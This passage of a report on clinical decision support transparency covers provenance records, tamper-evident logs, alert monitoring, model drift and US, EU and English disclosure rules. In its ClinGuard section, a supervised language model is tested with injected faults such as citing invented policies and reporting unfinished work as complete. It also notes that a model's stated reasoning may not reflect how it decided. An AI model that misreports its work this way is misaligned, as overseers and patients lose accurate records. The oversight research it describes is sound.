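The advice, the clearance and the creatinine result are entities. The dose check, the calculation and the blood test are activities, and the laboratory is an agent. The calculation also used the patient's weight, so a second branch leads from the calculation to "weight: 60 kg" and on to the admission two years earlier. The nurse's figure of 75 kg is a separate entity, because an entity never changes. No path connects the nurse's figure to the advice, so the investigator can see that the system did not use it.

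Hospital software consists of many programs, and each might structure its part of the graph differently. Curcin, Fairweather and colleagues (2017), in *Templates as a method for implementing data provenance in decision support systems*, solved this with templates, which are graphs with blanks. A template fixes in advance what the software must record for a given action. When the action happens, the software fills in the values, and a server checks that none is missing before storing the finished graph. Part of a template can repeat, for example when a doctor considers several diagnoses in one consultation.

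The researchers built this for a diagnostic tool that covered 78 conditions and ran inside family doctors' records software. The security software filled in one template when a doctor logged in, and the diagnostic tool filled in another for each consultation. Both contained the login session, which joined the two graphs. The researchers then wrote database searches for six questions an auditor might ask:

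- Which user started the session that led to this recommendation?
- How did the system confirm that user's identity?
- Which symptoms supported the diagnosis?
- Which body of evidence did the recommendation rely on?
- Which patients received a diagnosis based on a particular version of the evidence?
- Which versions of the records software and the diagnostic tool were in use?

Most of these searches work back from one recommendation, but the search for patients starts from a faulty version and finds everyone it may have affected. Such a search could find every patient whose QRISK2 score came from a faulty version of SystmOne.

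Curcin and colleagues collected graphs from 408 simulated consultations, in which 34 doctors saw actors playing patients. They estimated that a practice with eight doctors would add about 1,000 repeated segments a day, which an ordinary database can easily store. They did not check the graphs against a separate account of the consultations, so the test does not show how complete or accurate the graphs were. The graphs also did not trace how the medical rules were created, because people had compiled the evidence by hand.

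### Protecting the record from later changes

After a patient is harmed, a system's owner has a reason to alter its records. *Non-repudiable provenance for clinical decision support systems* (Fairweather, Wittner and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence against this that relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code.

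In one design, the system digitally signs the record of each step and gives the patient a copy. It also sends a signed hash of the record to an independent notary, who cannot read the patient's data from it. If someone later changes the patient's weight in the hospital's copy from 60 kg to 75 kg, the copy will no longer match the notary's hash.

The researchers tested three kinds of notary in simulations of a system that helps stroke patients manage their treatment. Each request related to a treatment recommendation took an average of 7.0 seconds with a distributed ledger, the technology behind blockchains, and 1.2 seconds with a file that programs could add to but not edit. The prototype generated its own timestamps, although the design called for an outside authority to supply them. A signature also cannot show that the original data were correct, so the old weight of 60 kg would pass every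 check.

### ClinGuard

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed record. The ClinGuard system supervises a language model that helps coordinate care, for example by arranging a patient's move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, but it does not give clinical advice. The model proposes each step, and a separate program checks the proposal against written policies. This program can approve the proposal, send it back for revision, veto it or pass it to a person. A decision support system could keep the same kind of record for each piece of advice.

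The record has a payload, which holds the medical and administrative content, and an envelope, which lets an auditor check that the record is authentic and in its original place in the log.

| Part | Main contents | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Hashes of the patient data, the proposal, the check and the resulting action | Whether anyone has changed them |
| Envelope | The previous envelope's hash and the time | Whether the entries are in their original order |
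| Envelope | A digital signature and the version of the checking program | Which component wrote the entry |
| Payload | References to the patient data and evidence, with retrieval times | What the system knew |
| Payload | Each policy clause applied, its version and whether the proposal passed | Why the program reached its verdict |
| Payload | Rejected options, with reasons | Why it did not choose something else |
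| Payload | Required sign-offs and their status | Who was responsible for approving the step |

Each envelope contains the hash of the one before it, so the entries form a chain. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An administrator with full control could still delete the latest entries or recalculate the whole chain. The design therefore requires the hospital to publish the newest hash regularly to an outside witness, because a rebuilt chain would not match the hashes already published.

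In an example from Wu and colleagues, a doctor places an order at 14:02 to discharge a patient to a nursing facility. The model proposes sending the referral documents. A policy requires a screening form, which is missing, so the program returns the proposal for revision and drafts a task for someone to complete the form. The payload also lists two facilities that the system rejected. One was closest to the patient's family, but nobody had confirmed that it could provide the care needed. The other could give the antibiotics but was outside the insurer's network. The entry is logged about a minute after the order, while the case manager's sign-off is still pending.

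This example also shows a risk of storing references instead of data. One reference is a search for the patient's most recent creatinine result, which may return a newer result if an investigator repeats it a month later. The investigator could tell from the hash that the data had changed but could not recover the old value from it, so the hospital also has to keep a copy of the original data.

#### How the researchers tested it

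The researchers ran ClinGuard on synthetic patients and on past hospital records. They introduced one of five faults into each of the language model's proposals and counted how often the right check flagged the altered proposal but not the original.

| Fault | Caught in 200 synthetic cases | Caught in 100 cases from hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Required document removed | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Invented policy cited | 99.0% | 100% |
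| Step taken before its conditions were met | 100% | 100% |
| Patient data out of date | 100% | 100% |
| Unfinished work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |

The figures for missing documents are low mainly because neither set of records contained the required screening form, so the check also flagged unaltered proposals. The high figures are less impressive than they look because the researchers derived the faults from the checks themselves, whereas no existing check may cover the mistakes that occur in practice. None of the five faults involved tampering with the log.

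Adding an entry to the log took less than 0.04 milliseconds, even when the log held 100,000 entries, and verifying a chain of that length took about two-thirds of a second.

The researchers have not used ClinGuard in live care. In the main performance test, ClinGuard approved none of the 674 proposals, partly because documents were missing from the data, so nobody knows how it behaves after an approval. The researchers used only one language model and did not ask investigators to reconstruct cases from the records. They plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals to measure how long placements take and how often staff have to redo work.

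### Override logs

Combining records from many cases can reveal problems that no single case would. The simplest combined record is an override log, which counts how often clinicians dismiss each alert.

Al Wahsh and colleagues examined six months of alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US health system. Its software generated 51 million alert events in hospital settings, of which about 3.7 million interrupted someone's work. Roughly 1,500 different alerts could interrupt, but 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode these 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75%.

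A high override rate helps reviewers find alerts to investigate, but they need other evidence to identify the problem. One alert warned doctors that nobody had verified a patient's home medications, and they overrode it 99% of the time. The content was reasonable, but the alert came too early. An expert panel explained that pharmacists and doctors share this task, and that the alert fired when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished.

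Another alert, for patients who were not in the right kind of isolation for their infection, suddenly began firing much more often in April 2023. The dashboards showed the increase but not its cause, and technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews revealed that the health system had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and that nurses at one site thought isolation checks were not their job.

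Clinicians can also be wrong to override an alert. For one patient in Ho Chi Minh City, a clinician dismissed or was unsure about five alerts in the six hours before staff recognised severe tetanus. Noori and colleagues could identify these alerts only because the log linked each response to what happened next. A hospital that switched off alerts just because clinicians dismissed them might lose some useful ones.

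### Firing rates and silent failures

An alert that has stopped firing produces no overrides, so starting with the most frequently overridden alerts, as the Mayo team did, would probably miss it. To catch such failures, a hospital has to track how often each alert fires and look for unexpected drops.

Suppose an alert normally fires 40 times a day, with a standard deviation of 6. After someone changes a drug code, it fires 34 times a day. A single day with 34 alerts would not look unusual. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect the change by adding up the daily shortfalls:

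new total = previous total + (40 − today's count) − 3, but never less than 0

The allowance of 3, half a standard deviation, stops ordinary variation from accumulating. At 34 alerts a day, the total grows by 3 each day and passes a warning level of 24, or four standard deviations, on the ninth day.

This works only if the normal rate stays fixed. The amiodarone reminder in Boston appeared less and less often over several years, and a hospital that recalculated the normal rate every month might have treated each small fall as the new normal. The hospital could instead divide the number of reminders by the number of patients taking the drug. But if it counted those patients with the same outdated code, both numbers would fall together and the ratio would look normal. The patient count has to come from an independent source, such as the pharmacy's record of the drugs it has dispensed.

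Several statistical methods can detect such changes. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison of six methods on four decision support systems with known malfunctions. The methods found all the malfunctions. A hospital choosing between them would also need to know how many false alarms each raises.

Routine monitoring can be fairly simple. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a reminder about shingles vaccination that a learned model could suppress. The team logged its behaviour daily and reported weekly on the number of reminders, the share suppressed and the number of vaccines ordered. If the volume departed from its earlier pattern, staff could examine that day's log and patient data.

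### Drift in learned models

A learned model can become less accurate while still producing scores at the usual rate. This often happens because of drift, which is a change in the patients, the data or the way staff work. Ko (2026) lists drift and alert burden among the things hospitals should control in predictive models, and emphasises managing versions and being able to trace sources for generative models.

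In Bern, Noori and colleagues used the log to find a fault that earlier testing had largely missed. BEACON uses each patient's lactate results, and in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, its average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last result was less than two hours old but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to predict a lower risk when there was no recent test, because doctors test patients they are worried about. A doctor watching the score fall could easily think the patient was improving.

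The developers had looked for this problem and found only a small effect, but their analysis left out times when lactate or blood pressure was missing, which is when old results matter most.

Clinicians had complained about alarms just after admission. In the same log, 16.5% of alarms came in a patient's first hour, when a doctor was usually paying close attention anyway, so the unit made a quick improvement by no longer sending those alarms to doctors.

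In New York, researchers logged 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model of which patients will miss appointments. For evening appointments, the predicted no-show rate was 31.7%, but the actual rate was 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of all predictions, so this error would barely have affected an overall accuracy figure. In severe weather, more patients missed appointments and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from its usual 0.646.

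Checking many groups over many periods also produces false alarms. In Bern, a CUSUM chart briefly passed its warning level because BEACON seemed to have become much less accurate for one sex than the other. The gap then shrank, and the researchers think it appeared because each period included few patients.

It is hard to say how many hospitals keep such records. Noori and colleagues report that at least 377 US health systems and providers had tried or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025, but this figure does not show how many monitored the tools. The researchers say that AI in use is rarely evaluated systematically and that no widely adopted standard exists for recording each use.

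### What a log cannot settle

#### Repeating a language model's answer

A rule-based system should give the same advice whenever it receives the same inputs and rules, but a language model may not. A hospital system in San Diego used a language model to extract information from patients' notes for reports on sepsis care, and asked it the same questions several times. On average, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time. They always agreed on whether the patient was pregnant, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the notes described an infection. When asked whether a note meant that the patient had left hospital, the model gave inconsistent answers for 36.6% of patients.

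The hospital has to save the model's answer along with the question and the model's version, because the same version may answer the same question differently. An investigator can later ask the question many times to estimate how often the model gives that answer, or remove a fact from the case and run it again to see whether the answer changes, as researchers did with Decision2Care. Both checks require access to the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. MedLog can also store the model's written reasoning, though this may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

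#### Sequence and cause

A log can show that a doctor changed a dose two minutes after an alert, but the doctor may have acted because a pharmacist phoned.

Comparing large numbers of records also doesn't establish whether an alarm led to a test. In Bern, 74% of patients had a lactate test within four hours after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% in similar periods without one. The alarms may have prompted some of the tests, but doctors could also have independently noticed the deterioration that triggered the alarms. The hospital is running a randomised trial of care with and without the alarms, which can test whether they improve outcomes.

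#### Privacy

A complete log contains sensitive information about patients and a detailed history of what each clinician saw and did. It may also help an attacker work out which patients were in a model's training data, or copy the model. Hospitals can limit access to the log and store references to patient data instead of copies. References expose less, but an investigator can use them only if the original data remain available and unchanged.

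Hospitals can also save space and reduce risk by keeping full details for only a sample of cases. A sample is often enough to detect drift, but it will not help the woman with the blood clot if her case was not in it. One solution is to keep a short record of every case and save full details when the risk is high or the software has just changed.

#### Who reads the records

The Bern unit produced almost 2,000 records a day from 212 patients over about four months. Nobody could read them all, so software has to pick out unusual records and people with clinical knowledge have to interpret them. At the Mayo Clinic, this work took a panel of more than 30 experts, plus interviews about an alert the panel did not know. The team also found that it was often unclear who was responsible for an alert after its launch.

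Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ClinGuard can record the upkeep of its policies but cannot provide the staff to do it. A law that requires a hospital to keep logs does not provide the staff either. The amiodarone reminder appeared less and less often for more than three years before a researcher noticed by chance. A daily count would have helped only if someone had been responsible for checking it.

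## What must developers disclose by law?

The law requires developers to disclose only part of the information clinicians and hospitals need about a decision support system, and which part depends on the country and the type of software. In the United States, some software is not regulated as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis for its advice. Until December 28, 2026, many developers there must also provide a standard description of their predictive tools. The European Union is introducing duties for AI in medical devices, and England requires a written argument that health software is safe.

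### When decision support is not a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on January 29, explains the four conditions that software must meet to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
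2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The limits on inputs mean that a lot of software counts as a device. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. A model that reads X-rays is also a device, even if it explains its answers well.

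The software also has to leave the decision to the professional. A ranked list of treatments meets this condition, but a single specific instruction does not. However, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Software that advises patients or their carers instead of professionals is a device.

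The enoxaparin alert uses a finished creatinine result and a dose from the drug's label, and the doctor makes the decision. The alert would probably not be regulated as a device, as long as she can review the basis for the proposed dose.

### What a clinician must be able to review

FDA recommends giving the clinician four kinds of information:

- **Intended use:** the software's purpose, who should use it and for which patients.
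- **Inputs:** the data it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have.
- **Method and validation:** a plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. A doctor should be able to judge whether the data represent her patients and whether performance is untested or variable in some groups.
- **Knowns and unknowns:** relevant facts about this patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

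Only the knowns and unknowns have to appear in the software's output. The rest can be in the labelling, which a doctor may never read. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends showing the facts most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. A developer should provide this information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

The guidance is not binding, so developers can choose another approach, but the condition itself is part of the statute.

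One of FDA's examples is a program for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease. It uses a patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up, such as an office visit or a breathing test. The program shows the clinician both inputs, along with when the steps were measured and how it collected the data. It also shows the patient's averages over time beside those of similar patients, and warns if step counts are missing for some days or vary widely. The clinician can then consider whether the patient has become less active or just stopped wearing the step counter.

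For the enoxaparin alert, similar information would include the creatinine result, the patient's weight, the dates of both and the version of the label. It is less clear whether the alert would have to mention that its equation assumes steady creatinine, since a result of 1.4 mg/dL is neither missing nor corrupted. FDA does recommend that the inputs omit no material information, and a kidney specialist could argue that yesterday's result of 0.8 is material. But a developer could reasonably read the guidance and not think to display that earlier result.

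A developer can describe a neural network's training data and validation in plain language without being able to explain how the network weighted a particular patient's results. The FDA says that seeing how the logic was applied to the patient helps a clinician understand a recommendation, but its guidance sets no standard for how much of a learned model's calculation the clinician must be able to follow.

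### Why urgent tools do not qualify

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the condition on independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to check the advice. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Small changes in a tool's purpose can therefore bring it under active regulation:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA intends to regulate as a device |
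|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

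In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis or a stroke, for example, is a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. They add that FDA used to consider urgency under the condition about recommendations and now considers it under the condition about independent review. This makes more sense, since an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but a doctor may not have time to review it independently.

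In principle, either the clinician can check the software or FDA oversees it. But the exemption depends on whether the software is intended to let clinicians check its advice, not on whether they actually do so or catch its mistakes. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians often followed wrong advice even when they had time to read an explanation. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their approach meets the condition. A test that included some wrong recommendations would be more informative than one that only asked clinicians whether they understood the screen.

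### The 13 and 31 source attributes

A separate set of US rules covers electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for these products. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review. In the HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) revised the certification requirements for decision support, with effect from January 2025. The revised requirements list "source attributes", items of information that certified software must make available to users.

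The number of attributes depends on the type of tool. Evidence-based tools, such as the enoxaparin alert, have 13. Four of these are a citation for the medical evidence, the developer, the source of funding, and the release and revision dates. The other nine are whether the tool uses the patient's race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances or health status assessments.

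Predictive tools are learned models, such as Epic's sepsis model. Developers do not have to include such tools in certified software, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, but if they do, they must supply the source attributes. There are 31 of these, often called a "model card":

| Subject | Number | What the developer describes |
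|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, the value produced and the type of output |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, use of demographic and similar inputs, and relevance to the setting |
| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
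| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place, who ran it, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in internal and external data, and any studies of outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer checks validity and fairness over time, and local results |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the model and corrects problems |

The funding attribute would have been useful to a doctor who suspected that a company had paid for an alert, as in the Practice Fusion case. The card could have large gaps. For example, if no external validation was available, the developer could comply by saying so. A hospital would still learn something important from that before buying the product.

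Even a complete card could omit important assumptions. None of the 31 attributes expressly requires developers to say how they defined the outcome in the training data or what the software uses in place of a missing value. For example, the developer of a sepsis model could describe its output as the likelihood of sepsis without mentioning that the training data counted sepsis as starting when a doctor ordered antibiotics. Developers might disclose such assumptions under known limitations, but only if they recognise them as limitations.

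HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish information about how they did so. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes another function that lets a hospital export clinicians' feedback on a tool, along with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This record can show that a doctor overrode the enoxaparin alert, but it does not have to include the patient's weight or creatinine result, so an investigator could not reconstruct the advice from it.

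### What HTI-5 removes

ONC announced the HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, it takes effect on December 28, except for a few instructions that take effect on January 1, 2027.

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that certified software will no longer have to display the source attributes, and developers will no longer have to keep them up to date or meet the risk management requirements for predictive tools. Pennic does not list the duty to let hospitals export feedback among the removed paragraphs.

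The change may affect written rules as well as learned models. Pennic reports that ONC removed the paragraphs on source attributes, which in HTI-1 also contained the 13 attributes for evidence-based tools. If ONC deleted those paragraphs completely, it also ended the requirement, in place since 2012, that certified software let users look up who funded an alert. FDA's guidance on independent review does not list funding among the information a clinician should have.

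ONC had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria but removed only 14. It revised another seven, including the one on decision support, and left 39 unchanged, including those on privacy, security and usability. The rules against withholding health information remain in force.

In ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, the agency gives its general reasons as reducing the burden on developers, increasing competition and encouraging innovation. It estimates savings of $1.55 billion, a figure that covers all the changes and not just the model cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises three reasons for removing the cards:

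- Clinicians rarely opened them during care.
- The cost of complying discouraged investment.
- The safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

At the proposal stage, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

A large majority of public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers are the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

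ONC is probably right about clinicians, and the Dutch interviews described earlier support this. But even very few views during care would not answer the objection, because a purchasing committee might read a card once, before any patient is involved, and reject the product for the whole hospital.

The argument about FDA is weaker, because FDA oversight cannot fully replace a rule that made developers describe their software. Some decision support software falls outside device regulation, partly because clinicians are supposed to be able to review the basis for its advice, and FDA does not routinely examine that software before sale. The antidiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals will still need information from developers to do this.

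Hospitals can require the same 31 items in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with each update. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small practice that buys a standard product probably cannot. The small practice is also less likely to have staff who can test the software.

### The European Union

EU medical device law requires most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment to be assessed by an independent body before sale. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, builds on that law and classifies such software as high-risk if it uses AI. A manufacturer can cover both laws in one set of technical documents and one assessment.

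Simple alerts may fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The enoxaparin alert is probably outside the Act for this reason, although it could still be a medical device. A program like MYCIN, which draws inferences from encoded knowledge, is more likely to count as AI.

High-risk systems have duties in three areas that bear on transparency:

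- **Logging:** The system must automatically record events throughout its lifetime, and the organisation using it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. A medical system's logs must help people detect risks and monitor its operation, but the Act does not expressly require them to include every input value.
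- **Information for users:** The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required input data. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups and explain how to interpret the output.
- **Human oversight:** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

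The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. A patient whose enoxaparin dose changed because of a learned model would therefore usually not have this right.

Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed these duties for AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For the separate list, which includes emergency triage, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hospital could use an older model for years without receiving the new information. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to medical device law that would stop most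 of the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices.

### England's clinical safety standards

Two standards in England cover health software, whether it uses written rules or a learned model. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that install and use the software. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. They also require a plan for managing risks, a log of hazards and a safety case report.

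The hospital needs its own safety case, so it has to consider local risks the manufacturer may not know about. For the enoxaparin alert, the manufacturer could list rising creatinine as a hazard and propose a warning. The hospital could add that its wards often copy old weights into new records, and require nurses to weigh patients on admission. Both organisations also have to review their safety work when the software changes.

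The standards require people to look for dangerous assumptions more directly than HTI-1 or the FDA guidance does. But the resulting documents are mainly for safety officers and managers. A doctor using the alert would benefit from the hazard log only if someone had used it to change the software, her training or the ward's routine. The standards also depend on people recognising hazards, and for years nobody recognised the hazard from SystmOne's wrong QRISK2 inputs.

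### Who learns what

| Rules | Main audience | Knowledge | Behaviour | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's guidance on independent review | Clinicians | Sources, method and data | Validation results | Intended patients, and missing or unexpected values |
| HTI-1 model card, until December 28, 2026 | Users of certified records, including hospital teams | Origin and training data | Performance and monitoring | Intended use and known limitations |
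| EU AI Act | Hospitals and staff overseeing the system | Training data, where relevant | Accuracy, known risks and logs | Intended purpose and required inputs |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Safety officers | Only as it affects safety | Hazards and how to control them | Conditions on which the safety case relies |

Patients get little from these rules, apart from the EU's limited right to an explanation. The documents mostly describe a product or an installation, and they stay the same while a patient's condition changes. The main exception is FDA's recommendation to show missing or unexpected values, because what the software shows can differ each time it gives advice.

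None of the rules expressly requires a system to indicate when an assumption behind earlier advice has failed. For the woman with a kidney infection, a system could show the revised levofloxacin dose but leave the outdated metformin advice unchanged. The law would help her doctor see this problem only if someone had anticipated it. In England, a safety officer who identified it would have to record it as a hazard and decide how to control it. In the EU, the manufacturer would have to address it if it was a known or reasonably foreseeable risk.
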